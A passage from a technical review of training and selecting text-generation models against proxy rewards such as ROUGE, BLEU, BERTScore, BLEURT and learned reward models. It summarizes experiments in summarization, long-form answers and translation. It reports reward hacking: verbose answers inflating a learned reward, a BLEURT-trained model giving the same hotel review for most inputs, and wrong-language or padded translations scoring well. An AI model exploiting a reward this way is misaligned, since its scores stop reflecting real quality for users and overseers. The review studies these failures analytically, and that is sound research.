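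Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 for the system trained on ROUGE-L and 2.20 for the system trained on the learned reward (p = 0.0057). The system trained on the learned reward had the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE-trained system had it for 15%. As usual, the ROUGE-trained system had the higher ROUGE scores, with a ROUGE-L of 38.5 compared with 37.5. Six of its summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward.

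Böhm and colleagues also compared three systems that copy whole sentences, using 30 articles and five raters. The order by human rating was the reverse of the order by ROUGE-1.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | learned | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Chen and Bansal's, without rephrasing | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |

These are three separate systems that differ in more than their rewards. NeuralTD also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences. The comparison on 20 articles is smaller but is better evidence about the reward itself.

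That comparison shows that the learned reward led to better summaries, but not that ROUGE-L made the summaries worse, because nobody rated the summarizer before its reinforcement learning. In Chen and Bansal's own test on 100 articles, people preferred the ROUGE-trained system to an earlier one without reinforcement learning, for both relevance and readability. Training on ROUGE seems much safer when the policy can only choose sentences and so can't produce fragments.

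The other gap is length, because Böhm and colleagues made the summarizer with the learned reward stop adding sentences once a summary reached 1.2 times the reference's length. They did this to match the original system's typical length. If their learned reward favored long summaries, this limit would have hidden it.

A reward learned from human judgments also isn't always better than ROUGE. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data. A model trained on a random set had a rank correlation of 0.60 with experts' ratings of relevance, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-1. A model trained on the comparisons labelers disagreed on most had a correlation of only 0.09.

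### Four rewards for long answers

The most direct modern comparison is Li and colleagues' experiment with PrefBERT, from June 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO and about 29,500 prompts from three collections:

- ELI5 holds questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with users' answers as the references.
- Alpaca holds instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model.
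- LongForm pairs human-written documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them.

Each policy was trained on one of four rewards. Two were the fixed metrics ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was GRM-LLaMA-3B, a reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 80,000 comparisons. It scores an answer given the prompt, without a reference. The fourth was PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 rated answers. Its predicted rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as the reward.

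Over the whole training run for the 3B policies, ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 and BERTScore by 0.25. Li and colleagues call both increases minimal, though 0.25 isn't small for a score with a maximum of 1. The reward from GRM-LLaMA-3B rose as the answers got longer. By step 60 the policy was filling the entire 1,024-token limit, and the reward leveled off at around 0.6. PrefBERT's reward kept rising and followed length less closely.

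The other three curves all look like saturation, but for different reasons. ROUGE-L hardly moved. GRM-LLaMA-3B's reward stopped rising because the policy's answers had reached the maximum length set in the training software. If the limit had been 2,048 tokens, the reward might well have kept rising as the answers got even longer.

### GPT-4 and people disagreed about the longest answers

GPT-4 rated every policy's answers on a scale of 1 to 5, with instructions to consider accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness. Four authors rated a smaller sample from the 3B models by the same criteria, without seeing which model wrote each answer. The table also includes the models before this training and versions that Li and colleagues trained only to imitate the references.

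| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Imitating references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 scored the GRM-LLaMA-3B policy highest of the 3B models, at 3.99, but people gave it 2.55, well below the untrained model. The gap was widest on ELI5, where GPT-4 gave it 4.29 and people gave it 2.30. The raters found its answers wordy and incomplete. Its answers averaged 710 words, which is close to what fits into 1,024 tokens, so many probably broke off before the end. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high scores to the known tendency of language-model judges to favor long answers.

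This is a clear case of overoptimization against a learned reward. The result also depends heavily on the judge, since GRM-LLaMA-3B would have looked like the best of the four rewards if Li and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 alone.

At 3B, training on the fixed metrics made little difference. GPT-4 judged both policies slightly worse than the untrained model, while people judged them slightly better. The policies tended to give generic answers. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, for example, they defined each one instead. Li and colleagues suspect that the nearly flat scores gave the policies too little to learn from.

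At 1.5B, GPT-4 rated answers much lower after training on the fixed metrics. The share it rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 9% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. No human raters checked this. If the answers became much shorter, GPT-4's bias toward longer answers would exaggerate the decline, but length alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

The 1.5B results also help separate the effect of human judgments from the effect of dropping the reference, which Stiennon and colleagues' comparison couldn't do. PrefBERT was trained on human ratings but compares answers with the same references as ROUGE-L. On ELI5, where the references are casual Reddit comments of mixed quality, GPT-4's average score for the 1.5B model's answers fell from 3.61 to 2.66 after training on ROUGE-L and rose to 4.10 after training on PrefBERT. A reward can therefore improve answers even when its references are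 poor, and how it uses the references matters more than their quality.

The reference may even have protected PrefBERT from the length problem. PrefBERT could compare a 700-word answer with a reference, and the references average 185 words, whereas GRM-LLaMA-3B had no reference. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the two models also had different training data.

### How far to trust the human ratings

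The human ratings may be biased because the raters co-wrote the paper that proposed PrefBERT. The models' names were hidden, but the raters may still have been able to tell the models apart, because the PrefBERT policy formatted 81% of its answers with markdown, compared with 22% for the ROUGE-L policy and 24% for the BERTScore policy.

The published numbers don't fully add up. PrefBERT's averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, yet its overall average is 3.36, which is lower than all three. Taking the plain mean of the dataset columns gives a different order around the middle:

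| Training, 3B model | Overall, as published | Mean of the three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 3.55 |

Whether the fixed metrics slightly helped or slightly hurt depends on which column is used. The sample may also be smaller than the 150 prompts that Li and colleagues describe. They report that 13.41% of the imitation model's answers got a rating of 4 or 5, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage. 11 out of 82 does, and most of the other overall percentages also match whole numbers out of 82.

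With 82 ratings per model and a typical standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 0.16. The published gap between PrefBERT and the untrained model is about that size, so it could be chance. The gap between GRM-LLaMA-3B and the untrained model is four times as large and appears in both columns. The verbosity failure, which counts against a learned reward, is therefore the best-supported finding from the experiment's human ratings.

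ROUGE-L and BERTScore also don't represent every fixed metric. The models that Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU performed about as well as models trained on a reward model.

### Training on BERTScore in 2026

Two newer experiments used BERTScore as a reward, and optimizing it hard wasn't useful in either. The more informative one is an ablation (a test that changes one component at a time) by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from a vector that a language model had computed while reading it. A reconstruction is supposed to match the original, so any failure here can't be excused by the usual argument that a good summary need not resemble the reference.

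The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better output in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. For each text, they sampled eight reconstructions, paired a high-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, and trained on about 18,000 such pairs. They did this separately with BERTScore and with two scores from a language-model judge. The judge scores measured whether a reader of the reconstruction could answer a question about the original's main point ("gist") or about a detail.

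| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore didn't even raise BERTScore. Higher scores were possible, since 5% of the sampled reconstructions scored above 0.85. Gist and detail fell slightly, but by less than the normal variation between runs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main training with five random seeds, the gains had a standard deviation of about 0.01. The result is best read as no change in BERTScore or content.

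Training on the judge-based rewards raised both content scores while BERTScore fell. Their advantage is somewhat inflated because the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the results. They also aren't learned rewards in the sense used here, because they weren't fitted to human ratings of reconstructions. The experiment shows that a policy may still have more to learn when a BERTScore run goes flat.

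The other experiment mixed BERTScore with different rewards. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to speak as a film character after watching a clip. One of its four rewards was the BERTScore between the generated line and the reference line. Raising BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, with the other three at 1.0, lowered all three quality scores from a language-model judge. For example, fidelity to the character in the situation fell from 70.5 to 67.3 out of 100.

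That is a surprisingly large effect for a small change in one weight. The average over the three scores dropped to 70.3, barely above the 69.8 of a model with no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that too much weight on matching the reference favors surface similarity. However, they report single training runs for their main results, so an unlucky run is hard to rule out.

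### Which runs passed a peak, and which stayed flat

Some of these policies got worse during training, and others hardly changed. The table sorts the runs that were rated both before and after training on a single reward.

| Run | Proxy during training | Quality from start to end | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L (2017) | rose | readability 6.76 to 4.18 | passed a peak |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L (2019) | rose | readability 7.07 to 2.14 | passed a peak |
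| Long answers, 1.5B, ROUGE-L and BERTScore | not reported | GPT-4 rating 3.21 to 2.62 and 2.47 | passed a peak, according to GPT-4 |
| Long answers, 3B, GRM-LLaMA-3B | rose, then leveled off | human rating 3.21 to 2.55 | passed a peak, according to people |
| Long answers, 3B, ROUGE-L | rose by 0.05 | little change | nearly flat score |
| Long answers, 3B, BERTScore | rose by 0.25 | little change | higher score without a clear gain |
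| Reconstruction, BERTScore (2026) | no change | little change | flat score |

The 3B BERTScore run is the most ambiguous. Training raised the policy's score, but its final quality was about where it began. Quality may have stayed level, or it may have improved and then declined. Ratings of a few intermediate versions would show which happened.

Li and colleagues' human ratings cover only the final policies, so they can't show which reward's policy peaked first. The GRM-LLaMA-3B policy had reached the length limit by step 60, so its answers may have started to get worse very early, perhaps before those of any policy trained on a fixed metric.

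## What does translation gain from optimizing BLEU, embedding overlap or a learned metric?

Optimizing learned metrics has produced the clearest improvements in translation and some of the worst collapses, while optimizing BLEU usually changes quality little. Optimizing embedding overlap, which BERTScore measures, has had mixed results. Translation researchers have compared more metrics than researchers working on summaries or long answers, but they mostly judged the results with other metrics, so the few experiments with human ratings matter most.

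### Choosing the translation most like the others

Translation systems usually translate with beam search, which builds a sentence by keeping the few most probable partial translations at each step. The most probable translation isn't always the best. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage". Beam search produced the literal "with announcement". Human translators wrote "predictably" or "on cue", but the model gave their translations far lower probabilities.

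Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses differently:

1. Draw N translations of the sentence from the model.
2. Score each one against all N samples, treating every sample as if it were a reference.
3. Keep the translation with the highest average score.

With *u* for the metric and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of samples, the choice is

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{H}}u(h,y)$$

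A sample unrelated to the source sentence usually resembles few of the others, so its average similarity is low. MBR needs no human reference, but it takes N² comparisons, or a million for N = 1,000. Because it picks one of N samples, the KL formula for best-of-N is an upper limit here too, so choosing among 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats, whichever metric is used.

### Professional translators preferred BLEURT's choices

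Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters, then used each of five metrics to choose among them. One was BLEU, and another was chrF, which counts shared character sequences. A third, YiSi, matches words by their BERT vectors and was not fitted to human ratings, so it is the most similar of the five to BERTScore. The other two were versions of BLEURT, a learned metric.

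Nine professional translators then marked the errors. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. The last column shows how much each set of translations overlaps with the beam search output.

| Method | Errors, English–German | Errors, German–English | BLEU, English–German | Overlap with beam search (BLEU), English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
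| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 | 34.3 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 | 34.7 | 77.0 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 | 34.2 | 69.8 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 | 34.2 | 71.9 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 | 29.2 | 50.6 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 31.5 | 33.9 |

For English–German, translations chosen with BLEURT had about a fifth fewer error points than those from beam search. These are the only statistically significant improvements over beam search in the table. BLEU dropped sharply, so anyone judging by BLEU alone would have rejected the better translations. With BLEURT v0.2, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7.

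Selecting translations by BLEU did little harm and little good. It raised BLEU by 0.4 points over beam search and mostly returned sentences similar to the beam search output. The overlap between the two was greater than the overlap between the outputs of any two competing translation systems.

YiSi did worst for English–German, with error scores 20% higher than beam search, but did slightly better than beam search for German–English. This may be because YiSi used an English BERT for English output but a multilingual one for German. The German–English gaps are too small to support a ranking, though. The whole range is about a tenth of a minor error per sentence, and the human translation scored worse than every machine output because it contained critical errors.

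People rated the translations chosen with each metric only at N = 1,000 candidates, so the ratings can't show which metric peaked first. Freitag and colleagues varied the number of candidates only for BLEURT v0.2, and they measured the result with BLEURT v0.2 and human references. By that measure, MBR overtook beam search with 8 candidates for English–German and 13 for German–English, and it was still improving at 1,000.

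### The same metric failed with a weaker model

BLEURT's advantage disappeared when Freitag and colleagues sampled from a smaller translation model with 93 million parameters. Compared with beam search, selecting by BLEURT v0.2 raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered professional translators' ratings from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6. With the larger model, the same procedure had raised ratings from 4.47 to 4.67. Whether selecting by a metric improves translations therefore depends on the candidates as well as the metric.

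The gain also depends on what the metric compares. Freitag and colleagues tried ordinary best-of-N with two versions of COMET-QE, a learned metric that reads only the source and the translation. Ratings fell to 4.05 with one version and 3.44 with the other, both below beam search. Some of the chosen translations had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. COMET-QE scored each candidate alone, without the averaging in MBR that would have penalized such outliers.

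Comparing candidates with one another has an advantage over comparing them with one human translation. Freitag and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest BLEURT score against one human reference. It scored 0.774 against a second reference, while the MBR choice, made without either reference, scored 0.789. Selecting by a single reference favors candidates that share that translator's wording.

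### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training (MRT) changes the model's weights instead of choosing among its outputs. For a source sentence *x*, the model produces *k* candidate translations, and a metric compares each with the reference *r*. Turning the score into a loss Δ, which is low for good translations, the training lowers the expected loss:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(y_i)\,\Delta(y_i,r),\qquad Q(y_i)=\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(y_j\mid x)}$$

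Suppose three candidates have shares Q of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The risk is the average loss weighted by Q, which is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.60. Training makes the second candidate more probable because its loss is below average, and the third less probable because its loss is above average. The first candidate's loss equals the average, so training doesn't directly raise or lower its probability.

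Yan and colleagues used this method with 12 candidates per sentence to compare metrics in six translation directions. They started from models that had finished ordinary training, which took 163,000 steps for English–German. The table shows how much each metric rose when it was the training target, with the number of steps to its highest score in brackets. The last column shows the change in COMET during the BLEURT runs.

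| Direction | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | BLEURT | COMET during BLEURT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0% (0) | 0.7% (100) | 13.4% (550) | 15.0% (5,750) | −435% |
| German–English | 1.0% (50) | 0.1% (50) | 7.4% (450) | 0.4% (100) | +2.6% |
| English–Chinese | 0% (0) | 0.9% (250) | 7.0% (500) | 29.0% (3,500) | −349% |
| Chinese–English | 0.4% (200) | 0.8% (200) | 16.5% (550) | 1.7% (550) | +12.0% |
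| English–Finnish | 0.7% (100) | 0.4% (250) | 2.0% (800) | 2.2% (1,400) | −8.0% |
| Finnish–English | 0.5% (50) | 0.1% (300) | 1.5% (300) | 0.3% (250) | +1.0% |

The metrics have different scales, so the percentages aren't comparable between columns. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

BLEU and BERTScore both saturated, reaching their highest scores within 300 steps in every translation direction. The other metrics don't indicate that translations got much worse, and training on BERTScore raised COMET by up to 6% in five of the six directions. COMET had more room to rise, but its gains came with a 3% to 15% drop in BLEU. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether that drop reflects legitimate rewording or worse translations.

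### One hotel review for every sentence

The English–German model trained on BLEURT gave nearly the same translation for many very different inputs. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same two German sentences praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differs in one capital letter. The text is also poor German, since it contains the nonword "hilfehilfsbereit".

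Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. Its BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues trace the wording to the translation training data, which contains many hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and they scored well during training. The reason BLEURT scores them so highly is less clear, but they suspect a similar imbalance in BLEURT's own training data, some of which is synthetic.

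Translations appeared to improve early in the same run, before the collapse, as COMET and another learned metric, UniTE, rose together with BLEURT. To the extent that COMET and UniTE reflect human judgment, quality peaked well before BLEURT reached its maximum at step 5,750.

This kind of failure can also happen with a metric that wasn't trained on human ratings. Yan and colleagues also trained on BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to it. BARTScore wasn't fitted to human ratings, so it counts as a fixed metric here, and it failed more widely than BLEURT. BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions, and one German–English model produced repetitions of "Mallorca!" for many inputs.

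In every run where the optimized score kept rising for more than 1,000 steps, other metrics showed serious damage to the translations. Runs whose scores peaked sooner avoided a collapse. A long rise may therefore be a sign that the model is exploiting a flaw in the metric, and the early saturation of BLEU and BERTScore may have protected the translations.

Yan and colleagues also got better results for English–German by combining BLEURT with BERTScore. The repeated sentences disappeared, and both COMET and UniTE scores improved. Giving 40% to 60% of the weight to the ordinary imitation loss had a similar effect. BERTScore gained too little in these experiments to be a good target by itself, but it was useful as a constraint on BLEURT.

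### Crowd workers saw little difference between BLEU and BLEURT training

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) uses human judges to compare models trained with BLEURT as the reward and models trained with a smoothed version of BLEU. The models translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, training makes the highest-scoring of 10 candidate translations more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

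| Language pair | BLEU at the start | BLEU after BLEU training | BLEU after BLEURT training | BLEURT at the start | BLEURT after BLEURT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.2 | 31.0 | 28.9 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.1 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.2 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

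BLEU rose by less than a point, as in Yan and colleagues' experiments. BLEURT rose by 11% to 80%, and none of the BLEURT runs collapsed into a universal translation. All of those runs translated into English, and BLEURT also did no harm when Yan and colleagues translated into English.

Crowd workers then compared pairs of translations for three of the languages, with 50 sentences per language and three workers per sentence. The table combines the results across languages and lists how often the first model won and lost by majority vote. The other comparisons were ties.

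| Comparison | Adequacy (meaning) | Fluency | Coverage (nothing left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained vs. starting model | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| BLEU-trained vs. starting model | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |
| BLEURT-trained vs. BLEU-trained | 27% / 23% | 23% / 23% | 25% / 22% |

The votes support at most a weak version of Shu and colleagues' conclusion that BLEURT training tends to improve adequacy and coverage. With about 150 sentences, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so BLEURT's 4-point lead over BLEU in adequacy could easily be chance. The BLEU-trained model also led the starting model by more than the BLEURT-trained model did.

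The judging method may have favored the BLEU-trained translations. Workers compared translations with a reference and didn't need to know the source language, so they could have preferred wording close to the reference. Still, the experiment gives no good reason to think that training on BLEU harmed the translations. The Japanese results also suggest that an 8-point drop in BLEU needn't make translations much worse, because workers found the BLEURT-trained translations only slightly less adequate than the originals (26% wins, 29% losses).

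### Learned rewards without a reference

Quality estimation models are learned metrics that read the source and the translation but no reference. They are useful as rewards because developers can train on any text in the source language, even if it has never been translated. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them as rewards for LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model.

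The method, RAFT, repeats best-of-N. In each round, the model writes eight translations of each sentence and trains on the one with the highest reward. Choosing one of eight applies at most 1.2 nats of optimization pressure, but the pressure adds up because each round starts from the previous round's model.

He and colleagues tested the two models on two groups of languages, one with plenty of training data and one with little, which gave four settings. With COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT, their main measure of quality, fell in three of the four. BLEURT improved before declining in two of these settings and fell from the start in the third, the worst case.

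A Chinese sentence about drinking Red Label whisky illustrates the cause. The correct English translation, a short heading, got a reward of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking got 5.60, and a German translation got 4.58 although the task was to translate into English. Such errors were rare at first, but their high rewards got them selected as training data, and the model produced more of them in the next round.

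Optimizing NLLB for the COMET-QE reward on languages with little data raised its COMET score from 71.2 to 73.6 but lowered its BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4. He et al. found that many outputs were in the wrong language. Judging the result by COMET alone could have hidden this problem. COMET uses a reference, but it is closely related to COMET-QE and may share its faults.

The remedy was a rule that rejects any translation in the wrong language or of an implausible length. With that rule, BLEURT for the same model and languages rose to 65.9. Professional translators rated the output of a LLaMA model trained this way as better than or equal to its starting version's in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. They didn't judge the models trained without the rule, so the evidence for the collapse comes from BLEURT scores and He and colleagues' own inspection of the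 outputs.

### Does training on BLEU teach a model anything?

If BLEU training barely changes the translations, the small rise in BLEU may not come from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by training a German–English model twice. Its BLEU score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73 when the reward was BLEU, and to 30.72 when every output received a constant reward of 1.

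"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" attributes the gain to a "peakiness effect". Reinforcement learning samples words from the model and makes the rewarded ones more probable. The most probable words are sampled most often, so they tend to gain probability even if the reward doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Probability becomes more concentrated on the words that were already most likely, and that alone can raise BLEU.

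Simulations with realistic word probabilities also suggested that it is hard for training to make a better word the model's first choice. A rewarded word became the first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the actual translation model, when the reference word wasn't the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Choshen and colleagues had a theoretical objection to minimum risk training as well. Because the method compares only the sampled candidates, it doesn't maximize the expected reward over everything the model could write. They prove this with three outputs that have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 and probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ². The expected reward is

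$$R(\theta)=\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta-2\theta^2)=0.5+0.5\,\theta-\theta^2$$

which is highest at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295 instead. The proof is correct, but the cost in this example is tiny, since the expected reward is 0.560 instead of 0.563.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments in which the reward clearly mattered. They trained German–English models with BLEU as the reward, starting either from a model that had already learned from the same data or from one that had learned from a different kind of text and had to adapt.

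| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, basic method | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitating the references | – | 29.38 |

On familiar data, no method improved much, which agrees with Choshen and colleagues. On the new text, minimum risk training gained 6.7 points and the constant reward gained nothing. Subtracting the average reward helped because it makes the reward negative for below-average outputs, so training can push the model away from them. The basic method only pushes the model toward the outputs it samples, though more strongly toward some than others.

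Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied how much the model explored and found that gains in BLEU didn't track peakiness. Their results make it hard to argue that models never learn anything from BLEU rewards. But they also fit the idea that ordinary training achieves most of the available BLEU gains, leaving little for a BLEU reward to add on the same data. Both sides of the dispute measured success in BLEU, so they disagree about whether training can raise BLEU and leave open whether people would prefer the translations.

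### BLEU and COMETKiwi as rewards for language models

BLEU does have room to rise when training starts from a general language model. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese, using GRPO on about 13,000 examples without a KL penalty. The reward was BLEU, a quality estimation model called COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. XCOMET, a learned metric that uses a reference, scored the results separately.

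| Model | Reward | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English XCOMET | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 14.3 | 76.8 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3B | BLEU | 21.5 | 81.7 | 33.7 | 65.7 |
| 3B | COMETKiwi | 18.4 | 86.0 | 24.3 | 76.9 |
| 3B | Both | 22.5 | 84.1 | 36.3 | 72.1 |
| 7B | None | 18.2 | 85.0 | 31.1 | 69.8 |
| 7B | BLEU | 23.6 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 70.2 |
| 7B | COMETKiwi | 16.6 | 86.1 | 23.1 | 79.4 |
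| 7B | Both | 24.0 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 76.4 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by 5 to 18 points, far more than in the older experiments. XCOMET rose clearly in one of the four cases, hardly changed in another and fell in the other two. For the 7B model's translations into English, BLEU rose by 5 points but XCOMET fell by 3, so that run had passed its peak quality as measured by XCOMET.

Training on COMETKiwi raised XCOMET scores in all four cases, by up to 10 points, and Feng and colleagues found that XCOMET scores rose steadily during training. The two metrics belong to the same family, so part of this advantage may come from similarities in how they score translations. Without human ratings, the size of the real improvement is unknown.

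Adding COMETKiwi to the reward also produced higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone in all four cases, by 2.6 points for the 3B model's translations into Chinese. Training on BLEU alone therefore stopped short of the BLEU scores these models could reach. The learned reward may have helped by separating candidates that BLEU scored about the same, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Reference-free rewards in 2026

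Good reference translations of literature are hard to collect, which is one reason developers want rewards that work without them. Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, rejected BLEU, BLEURT and COMET as rewards for this reason. They also rejected COMETKiwi, because it correlates poorly with human judgment on literary text, and instead had a large language model grade each translation out of 100.

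Newer quality estimation models still have faults that training can exploit. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases in which MetricX, another learned translation metric, misjudges translations, and describes how these "holes" lead to reward hacking in multilingual training. *PEGRL* (2026) combines COMETKiwi with BLEU or chrF++, a version of chrF, and penalizes overly long outputs. This resembles the mixed rewards of Yan and colleagues and the length rule of He and colleagues.

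Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) ran the broadest test across languages in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They used GRPO to train NLLB models to translate English into 13 languages, with only the English side of the data. The reward averages COMETKiwi with LaBSE, which measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings. Overlap with human references, measured by chrF++, rose for all 13 languages. Since chrF++ wasn't part of the reward, this is better evidence of real improvement than a rise in a learned metric related to the reward would be.

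Annotators significantly preferred the trained model in only one of the four languages they judged, the one with the largest chrF++ gain. They compared 50 pairs of translations in each language without knowing which model wrote which. In Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.9 points, they preferred the trained model 68% of the time and the original 8%. In Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where it had risen by 0.4 to 2 points, they had no significant preference. Samples of 50 are too small to rule out a modest improvement in those three languages, but they showed no sign of serious damage.

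Tibetan translation collapsed when training continued for too long. The best version from a run of about 3,000 steps gained 3 points, but in a run of 10,000 steps the score fell from above 20 to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO scales rewards. Late in training, all the sampled translations of a sentence got almost the same reward, so dividing by the rewards' tiny standard deviation turned probably meaningless differences into large updates. If they are right, score saturation caused the collapse, whereas it did not harm the translations in Yan and colleagues' BLEU runs.

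Varying the strength of a KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 changed the best chrF++ score by only 0.2 points for Basque and 0.6 for Traditional Chinese. Training hadn't collapsed for either language, though, so these tests don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse for Tibetan. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues recommend checking translations on held-out text during training and keeping the best version of the model.

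## What shape does the quality curve have, and what moves its peak?

ROUGE agrees only weakly with human judgments, but that alone doesn't explain why quality peaks. In a simple statistical model, weak agreement lowers the quality curve without making it turn downward. Quality peaks only if the proxy is also misleading among its highest-scoring outputs. How soon the peak comes depends on how strong that effect is compared with the proxy's useful signal.

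### Weak agreement lowers the curve without bending it

Suppose that across a model's outputs for one prompt, proxy score and quality follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Outputs with a score of *s* then have an average quality of ρ*s*, so best-of-N raises quality by

$$\text{gain}(N)=\rho\,M_N$$

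where $M_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for N = 16 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. It never stops growing, though it grows slowly and stays below $\sqrt{2\log N}$, a classical bound that appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

To use this model we need ρ, and agreement on pairs supplies it. For two outputs, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also jointly normal with correlation ρ. The two differences have the same sign with probability

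$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The table converts agreement rates into gains, in standard deviations of quality. Stiennon and colleagues measured these rates on summaries from their 1.3B supervised model.

| Proxy | Agreement with labelers | ρ | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 1.97 |

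According to this model, choosing among 1,000 summaries with ROUGE helps about as much as choosing among six with the reward model.

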